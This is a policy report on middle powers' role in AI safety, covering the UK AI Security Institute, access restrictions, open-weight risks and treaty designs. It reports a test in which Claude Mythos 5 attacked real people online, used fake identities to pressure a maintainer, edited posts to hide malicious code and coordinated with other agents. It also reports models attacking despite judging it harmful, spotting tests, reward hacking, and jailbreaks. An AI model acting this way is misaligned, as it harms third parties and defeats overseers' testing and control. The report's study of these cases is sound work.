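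Authority is harder to build. AISI tests models that companies volunteer, so its influence depends on its reputation and the companies' goodwill. The EU can legally require evaluations, but it has less experience testing frontier models. The American government has few binding powers over model releases, yet companies have mostly done what it asked.

Tight American limits on AI development would not necessarily send safety work abroad. Bush's stem-cell policy withheld money from the research itself, but a cap on AI training would let most safety researchers continue their work. A law requiring tests before release would even create testing work in the United States that would not exist in a country without such a law.

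Limits on foreigners' access could have the opposite effect. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a longer order might have driven foreign-born safety researchers out of American laboratories. But it would also have stopped them from using the restricted models in London or Singapore, so they could not have continued the same work there.

### The British institute's July test

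The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest candidate for safety leadership outside the leading powers. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In April 2026, AISI reported that a preview version of Mythos had become the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

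AISI's most important finding came from a test that went wrong. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so that the models could download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most that the models could do.

In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged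 the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In some runs, AISI had also worded the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. The wording error doesn't explain all of the misbehavior, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

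AISI made mistakes too. It had no live monitoring of the test, and its security team noticed the problem only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when data left through an anonymity network. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, called the experiment good science and approved of the decision to disclose the incident. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring.

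### Why did Mythos 5 attack?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI tried to find out whether the model had mistaken real people for fictional ones or was willing to harm real people, which would be more worrying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let Mythos 5 continue with a simulator in place of the internet.

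After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and break the rules of the exercise. But even after 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also attacked frequently in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. The exception in the main comparison was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked, but its result is less reassuring because it seemed more aware that someone might be testing its alignment.

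The same problem led the researchers to leave GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study, because it recognised the simulation too often. Earlier in the year they had hidden their tests better. The abstract of *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that no tested model could reliably tell from real use. The two tests differ, so they do not measure a trend. But if newer models are better at recognising tests, an institute has to keep redesigning its methods, and it can check the new methods only if it keeps getting new models.

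Few outsiders could have done this research. Järviniemi and colleagues could see the models' complete reasoning, which companies usually only summarize for customers, and used versions without the cyber filters. A few people at AISI and Anthropic could also examine the unredacted transcripts together. Even so, AISI could not establish why the model's answers differed from its actions. The researchers suspect that its alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but checking this would require detailed information about the training. So a middle power can find an important fault in a frontier model without being able to explain or repair it.

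### When Washington closed access

According to Mayer Brown (2026), the June order applied to any foreign person worldwide, so it covered AISI and every other foreign tester. Approved American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. AISI had the model by 25 July, when the misbehaviour in its test began.

The interruption was short, but other institutes noticed that they had received little warning. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national safety institutes met in Seoul in July and asked for earlier information from the US government before it took such steps again. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, told Yoo of growing concern that American and Chinese controls could change who gets access to frontier AI. G7 leaders had already discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for allies,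 according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The order could also make companies more cautious about outside testing. The jailbreak that prompted it came from Amazon, which Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* describes as one of Anthropic's trusted testing partners. If a tester's discovery can lead a government to withdraw a product from the market, a company has a commercial reason to choose its testers carefully.

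Britain then lost pre-release access to a major model, although no formal order required it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although it gave comparable American organisations access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn. Britain still had some access, as AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release about a week earlier, according to a government spokesperson cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

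Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the developers are American companies and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. The request would delay AISI's access rather than ban it, but companies can release models so quickly that a delay of weeks would mean AISI tests them only after launch. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models went on sale on 22 September, two days before the report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

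On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets this as a softer American attitude to international safety work, though neither the White House nor the companies had commented. AISI's study of Mythos 5 later included Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so AISI did obtain the model it had missed in September, though it may not get the next one before release.

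After the September dispute, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called any UK strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considered the dispute a loss for safety generally, because AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. The October reversal weakens McBride's prediction a little. But the White House put AISI's early access at risk with only a request, and Britain had no legal power to demand it back.

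### Work that needs no frontier access

Much safety research does not need the US government's permission. Researchers can develop theory, design better tests or study open-weight models, which cannot be withdrawn once downloaded. Having the weights also lets them examine a model's internal workings, which even an institute with special access to a closed model may be unable to do. However, these open-weight models are some months behind the frontier.

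| Type of work | What it needs | Could a middle power do it without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and the design of tests | Researchers | Yes |
| Examining and altering a model's internal workings | Model weights | Yes, on open-weight models |
| Testing the behaviour of a released closed model | An ordinary account | Yes, unless the developer or its government blocks access |
| Testing before release or without filters | Special access | No, for closed models |
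| Finding out why training caused a fault | Training records | No, unless the developer has published them |

AI agents may soon let small teams do much more safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. A country with few specialists could in principle use the same approach to improve the models its own companies release.

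But such fixes may not work on the strongest models. Mythos 5 shows how test scores could mislead the agents. A test that asked it directly about harm would often have found good judgement, because the fault appeared only when it was struggling with a long task. A model that recognises tests could also score well by behaving better during them. Methods that fix small models might still fix large ones, but somebody would have to check this on a frontier model, which a permissive country without access to one could not do.

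Relying on agents would create another dependence, because the US government could cut off a foreign team's access to an American model. Open-weight agents would avoid that problem, but a team that relied on them might progress more slowly.

### Singapore's role

Singapore has concentrated on work that suits a small country with good relations with both leading powers. In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The institute studies how to test models and make them safer, and it has led international exercises to test how well safeguards work in different languages. Multilingual testing is useful at home because Singapore has four official languages and its neighbours speak many more. It also requires local speakers more than access to unreleased models.

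Singapore is better known in the field for bringing people together. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials met there and produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Participants came from leading American laboratories and Chinese universities, among other places. The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing a system's risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release by monitoring them and intervening if necessary. It argues that rivals can share some of this work without giving up much commercial advantage, just as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

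It is much easier to agree on a list of research topics than on who pays for the research or who must act on the results, and the Consensus bound nobody to do either. Still, American and Chinese experts wrote a common agenda in Singapore while their governments were competing over chips. Their agreement is better evidence of Singapore's usefulness than a new institute would be.

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Miro Plueckebaum, founder of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, proposed in The Business Times that Singapore could contribute as a convenor and testbed. Singapore has already shown that it can host such talks, although China's hostility to the San Francisco Declaration may make this harder. The testbed role would be new, and could involve engineers using data centres in Singapore to try out ways of checking that nobody exceeds an agreed training limit. The government has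 already offered to help the United States check how companies use chips there. China would be more likely to trust the method if its own experts could inspect it too.

Such a role would give Singapore influence over how the leading powers verify a limit, but not over whether they adopt one.

### Should middle powers try to lead?

Supporters of a larger role for middle powers point out that AI risks cross borders. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain planned to push for international regulation as the dispute over AISI's access ended. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that waits for companies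 to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Such a law could compel only companies that want to operate in the country. An American developer might respond to a strict British law by releasing its model in Britain late or not at all.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot steer AI development in the United States and China. Safety advocates have tried to do so through European law, lobbying, economic leverage and treaties. He expects these attempts to fail because the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and companies that find a rule too burdensome can ask the US government to intervene. European technology rules once spread while few politicians paid attention, but the US government now watches for foreign rules that affect American companies and may retaliate.

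Leicht also thinks the attempts do harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as a European import, and advocates lose influence at home if they ask their governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause. He would rather they helped their own countries prepare for AI. Governments could, for example, fund defences against AI-assisted crime and cyberattacks, and plan for the possibility that income moves from local workers to American companies. Better preparation could also make conflict less likely, since countries that feel threatened by advanced AI might take desperate steps to stop it.

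The events of September support his point about leverage, because they showed that Britain's best asset in AI safety depended on a White House request. But AISI doesn't fully fit the approach he criticises, because it doesn't write rules for American developers, and early knowledge of what models can do helps Britain protect its own networks. The July test served the national interest and also produced a finding about Mythos 5 that Anthropic then investigated itself. A middle power might influence developers more by finding faults they have missed than by threatening to regulate them.

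Leicht's case also depends on the American government resisting limits on its companies. If it adopted tight limits itself, foreign governments would no longer need to force them on it, and it might welcome their help with research and testing. Those governments would still have little say over what the limits were.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticized Amodei's plan for frontier companies to agree on safety standards and limits on progress, with help from the American government and relief from competition law. According to the Associated Press, Gomez wrote that the plan would let "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" decide how fast the technology advances. He also objected to a small group of companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

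Gomez has a commercial interest here, since Cohere competes with these companies and a standard designed around their budgets could be expensive for a smaller developer. But his concern is reasonable. Companies that agree to slow down together could also agree on rules that keep out competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell those rules from necessary precautions. Tests by an institute outside the United States could help, if the companies could not choose which models it tested. Gomez's objection is stronger against a private agreement than against an American law, although foreigners could not vote on either.

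### Do the institutes' tests fit together?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the EU, but not China. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, several institutes used shared methods to test two open-weight models in ten languages. They found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and that people still had to check the AI systems that graded the answers.

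Such exercises help institutes learn whether their results differ because of the model or because of how they ran the test. Even small choices can change a result. AISI's July test, for example, would probably have looked much less alarming with the internet switched off. But the language exercise used models that any member could download, so it shows only that institutes can coordinate when access is equal.

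Countries have not had equal access to the most capable models. In September 2026, American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 while the EU's cybersecurity agency was only starting to test Mythos 5, after months of talks. Two institutes cannot compare results on a model that only one of them has, even if they use identical methods. A trusted-partners scheme like the one G7 leaders discussed could solve this for close American allies, but it would probably leave out many other countries.

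Secrecy about testing methods is another obstacle. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations on the left and right asked for its release. Foreign institutes cannot make their tests compatible with a framework they have not seen, though some details of tests for dangerous abilities should stay secret because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them.

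AISI has been more open. It publishes some of its testing tools for anyone to use, and it is sharing the transcripts of the July incident with METR, an independent American evaluator, for a separate review. If METR reached the same conclusions, other governments would have more reason to rely on British findings.

Existing results do not suggest major disagreement between American and British testers. AISI and CAISI, for example, reached similar estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills. Unequal access is therefore a greater risk to their cooperation than scientific disagreement.

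With China, even the methods remain largely separate. The Chinese regulator's assessments partly concern political content, and it is not yet clear what kind of testing the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, would do. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to know that the other's models had passed a test it trusted. American and Chinese experts agreed in Singapore on what to research, but their governments have no shared test for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

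## Would safety standards fall?

Safety standards could fall in permissive countries, where developers might build systems less carefully because no law requires more care. They could also fall in the leading powers if governments loosened their own rules for fear of losing companies or falling behind.

### Are open-weight models less safe?

No developer in a permissive country has built a frontier model, so nobody can compare such a model with an American one. The closest substitutes are the open-weight models that developers in these countries would probably adapt. Faults in those models show how much safety work a developer in Singapore or Abu Dhabi might have to add. They don't show what effect loose rules would have, because most of the best open-weight models come from China.

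The AI safety company Gray Swan has tested closed and open-weight models for reward hacking, or cheating on a task instead of doing it properly. In one of its 25 scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, which were published in early December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1 percent of the time, while the four open-weight models ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 percent. But two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more than any of the open-weight models, at 50.9 and 62.8 percent.

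Closed models also differ widely in how well they resist misuse. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably get four of them to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. All four developers are American, so differences between countries' laws can't explain the gap.

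Open-weight models vary as much. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models working as agents. The models carried out the request in about 15 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December results. The rate was 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2 percent for M3.1 Flash, from China's MiniMax. At least one of the five attempts succeeded for 28.8 percent of requests. Arena has not yet tested closed models this way.

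A closed model can also do more damage when it misbehaves, because it is often more capable. In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took all 19 of the actions that clearly went beyond the exercise, according to *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the result does not describe the products customers use.

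These tests suggest that a developer's own effort matters more than whether it publishes its weights. So a permissive country could have a careful developer, but its laws would do little to improve a careless one.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Publishing a model's weights does change which safeguards can work. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, describes five practices:

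- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training the model to refuse dangerous requests
- monitoring how people use it
- controlling who gets access
- testing it before release

Monitoring and access control work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without either, and can also train it to stop refusing.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's September analysis of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards by retraining it at about $1,200. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for public release, did so in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers distrust open weights, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment also found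 that GLM-5.3 was good at writing attacks.

Some attackers would not need to remove safeguards. In July the British and American testing bodies examined Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, while the strongest American models, tested with safeguards off, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's weaker skills partly offset the risk from its weaker safeguards, but open-weight models match the abilities of earlier frontier models within months.

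To compare models' safety fairly, researchers have to decide whether to count filters that a user could remove. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This is realistic for an attacker, who would leave the filters out, but a hospital or bank could add them. The same open-weight model might therefore be reasonably safe in one country and dangerous in another.

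A developer can test how dangerous a model could be made before publishing it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks before releasing it in August 2025. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. A permissive country could require such tests without limiting the size of the models its companies train.

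### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot took more care with Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, the company noticed that general training on code was also making the model better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related data from two stages of training, including reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so the effect of the cuts can be measured.

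On Moonshot's test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, the version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

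Moonshot gave up some performance on purpose, which a developer that cared only about test scores would not have done. It said that it did not want open weights to extend what the most capable models could do in cyberattacks, and that the released model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard would weaken over time if closed models kept getting better at hacking, because Moonshot could release ever more dangerous models and still stay three months behind.

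Restoring missing knowledge is also harder than removing a filter, although a skilled user could train the model on security data again. The cuts did not obviously ruin the model's other skills, since it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. But Moonshot has not published a comparison of ordinary coding with and without the cuts, so their full effect is unclear.

### Would the leading powers loosen their own rules?

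Companies and politicians have often warned that strict rules would hand the lead in AI to a rival. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on American states' AI rules. Its supporters also cited China, but it never became law.

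The law professor Gilad Abiri collects these warnings in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls the policy behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the policy rests on three false promises.

Dropping a safety rule may not give a country a lasting lead in AI. Abiri points out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, the country gains a few months at most and may never restore the rule.

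Another promise is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He compares AI with cars, crediting environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. That gives the standards too much credit, because both companies also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries. A review that Abiri cites finds that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

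Abiri argues that deregulation would weaken national security, the last of its promised benefits, by making powerful tools available to hostile states and criminals, first for cyberattacks and disinformation and later for biological weapons. He fears that governments would eventually race to deploy systems that nobody could control. If every country deregulates for the sake of security, all of them end up less safe.

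Abiri's argument works better for tests, disclosure and liability than for a cap on development, because a test might delay a company by a few weeks, whereas a cap is meant to hold it back. Rivals catch up quickly, which makes a lead less valuable but also means they could soon overtake a company that stopped. And if AI systems increasingly build their successors, even a lead of a few months could be worth more than Abiri assumes.

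So far, fear of China has not pushed American policy steadily in one direction. After the warnings that Abiri quotes, the US government imposed its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and agreed the voluntary White House Accord. Companies' threats to leave have not always stopped legislation either. Sam Altman suggested in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. The EU adopted the act the following year, and OpenAI stayed.

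### Why a race can reduce care

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the fear of losing in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

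A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable each team is and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win with a safety just below s − Δ, which is also what victory would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore cuts its safety to win if

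s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader can thus maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

More competitors make a large lead less likely. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent, even if leaders take as much care as they can without losing their lead. But in the model, extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than taking risks.

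The same reasoning suggests what might happen if a law bound only the leader. Suppose the United States required the leading company in the example above to choose a safety of 0.8. A single foreign rival, 0.2 behind, could then win with a safety just below 0.6. The American company would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to about 40 percent.

Now suppose a second foreign team is only 0.05 behind that rival. The two foreign teams race each other, and to stay ahead, the one in front must cut its safety to 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. In this model, a group of closely matched developers in permissive countries would be much more dangerous than one developer with a comfortable lead.

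The model uses invented numbers and makes the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that safety always slows a team down. But a weaker AI system could still cause serious harm after another company had won. In Gray Swan's results, some of the most capable systems cheated least, which fits badly with a simple trade-off between safety and speed. A company may need to fix cheating to sell its agents, in which case competition would encourage that kind of safety. Competition would do less to encourage precautions against rare disasters that customers cannot see.

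### Weak rules can backfire

A country might try to avoid a race by leaving model developers alone and regulating only the companies that adapt their models for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule of this kind can make the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule.

In their model, a general developer gives an AI system some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it and can add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. A simple example shows how the rule backfires. Suppose each company receives revenue equal to the product's final safety and pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.5, because any further safety would cost it more than it earns. The product's final safety is then 1.

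Now suppose a regulator requires specialists to reach a safety level of at least 0.8. The general developer can then contribute nothing to safety, because the law will force the specialist to reach 0.8 alone. This saves the developer more than it loses in revenue. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business, but the product is less safe than before.

| Required safety | Added by developer | Added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
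|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 from the developer, 1.2 from the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Safety rules that apply to both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Without the rules, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of that work but receives only half of the extra revenue. With the rules, each can be confident that the other will also do the work.

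A small country's rules would probably not lower foreign developers' safety standards. Singapore is only a small part of Alibaba's market, so regulating the companies that adapt Qwen there is unlikely to make Alibaba take less care with it. A publisher of free weights may also earn nothing from the people who adapt them, in which case the bargain over revenue in the model does not apply. The danger would be greater if a large market such as the United States regulated AI in hospitals and banks but required nothing of the developers that supply them.

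### How strict markets raise standards elsewhere

Competition can strengthen rules. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described a California effect, named after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers built cars that met those limits because they did not want to lose such a large market. In 1990 Congress raised national standards to California's level and let other states choose between the national standards and California's stricter ones. Companies that already meet a strict rule have less reason to oppose it elsewhere, and may support it if it burdens their competitors.

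The law professor Anu Bradford found a similar pattern in the EU and named it the Brussels effect in 2012. Foreign companies often follow EU rules worldwide even when no other government asks them to. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers everywhere. Bradford argues that this happens when a jurisdiction has a large market, the expertise to regulate it and the will to set strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave the jurisdiction, and making separate versions of the product for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

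The United States has a large enough market to influence AI developers abroad. An Emirati company that wanted American customers would have to meet American rules on the products it sold them, wherever it developed those products. But a company might be able to avoid a limit on training in the United States by training its models elsewhere.

Whether a company would use the American version everywhere depends on the rule. A developer can easily put a strict filter on its service in one country and a loose one elsewhere, just as Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 different safeguards. A rule about training data would be more likely to affect the models offered in other countries. If a company removed cyberattack material before training, as Moonshot did, every copy of the model would lack it, and the company would need another training run to make a second version for less strict markets.

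Host countries also have reputations to protect. Hwang Woo-suk's stem-cell fraud embarrassed South Korea, and a serious AI accident could make foreign banks and technology companies lose trust in Singapore. Those companies are worth far more to Singapore than one careless laboratory. Argentina's president, by contrast, is advertising his country's lack of AI rules, so adding them might be politically harder for his government.

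Public safety scores could strengthen these pressures by helping customers avoid careless developers. The scores work only if customers care about safety, and many choose a model for its price or coding ability. A government may also respond to the threat of scandal by hiding accidents instead of preventing them.

### Models that nobody sells

Foreign markets mostly influence the safety of products that cross a border. California's exhaust limits applied to cars sold in the state, but not to smoke from the factories that made them. A developer in Abu Dhabi could use a dangerous model internally to write code or design its successor, and sell Americans only a safer product that passed every required test. Americans could not put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy the dangerous model, because it would not be for sale.

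Reputation doesn't help much with internal models either, because outsiders can't judge a model they don't know about. Groups such as Gray Swan and Arena test models they can use. If a dangerous internal model escaped or attacked other systems, the company and its host country might suffer for it, but only after the accident.

The publisher of a free model can avoid the pressure of foreign markets in another way. If it earns nothing in the United States, it loses no revenue when American law forbids companies there to use the model. American hospitals and cloud providers might obey, but people elsewhere could keep using their copies.

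Most leading publishers of open weights care about foreign customers. Moonshot both publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro and sells access to it, so it has a commercial reason to appear responsible. Its government could also tighten the rules. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that in July policy analysts thought a change in China's approach might be imminent. By contrast, a state-funded laboratory in a permissive country could give its models away with no foreign sales to protect, under a government that wanted them to spread.

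## What can the restricting powers do about countries that stay out?

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would bind only the countries that signed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. The two governments would have roughly that long to get other countries to join.

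The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It includes a complete draft treaty. MIRI also points out that a country outside the treaty could weaken it without building a dangerous model itself. Members would have to pay to monitor that country, and some might secretly move banned research there. Its companies could also undercut firms bound by the treaty, giving those firms a reason to lobby against joining.

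### Offers of access

The mildest approach is to offer countries benefits for joining. The leading powers could guarantee members access to the best permitted models, some computing power and a share of the economic benefits. MIRI suggests giving members access to supervised data centres and having richer members pay most of the early cost of monitoring.

The best precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The offer appealed to countries that wanted nuclear power more than nuclear weapons. A similar offer on AI would probably satisfy a government that wants good models for its hospitals, but not one that wants to be first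 to build something an AI treaty forbids.

Governments also have to believe the offer. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published by a research group at Oxford, warns that the United States and China could exploit countries that depend on their AI by restricting services or withholding the most advanced capabilities. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly this could happen. A guarantee would be more convincing if each member held its own copy of a model's weights, but a member could then retrain the model, or leave the treaty and keep it.

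Some offers could go to individuals instead of governments. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. MIRI proposes funded safety jobs for former AI developers on the same principle. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually, a sixth of the price of Stargate UAE's first phase. This would not keep people who expected to earn far more elsewhere or who thought the limit was wrong.

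### Certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's oversight of AI met international standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Even a careful company would lose customers abroad if its country were uncertified, giving it a reason to demand better rules at home.

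GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the international aviation and shipping bodies among the models for its plan. Aviation shows how countries can enforce standards by limiting market access. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023, even if the airlines themselves were safe.

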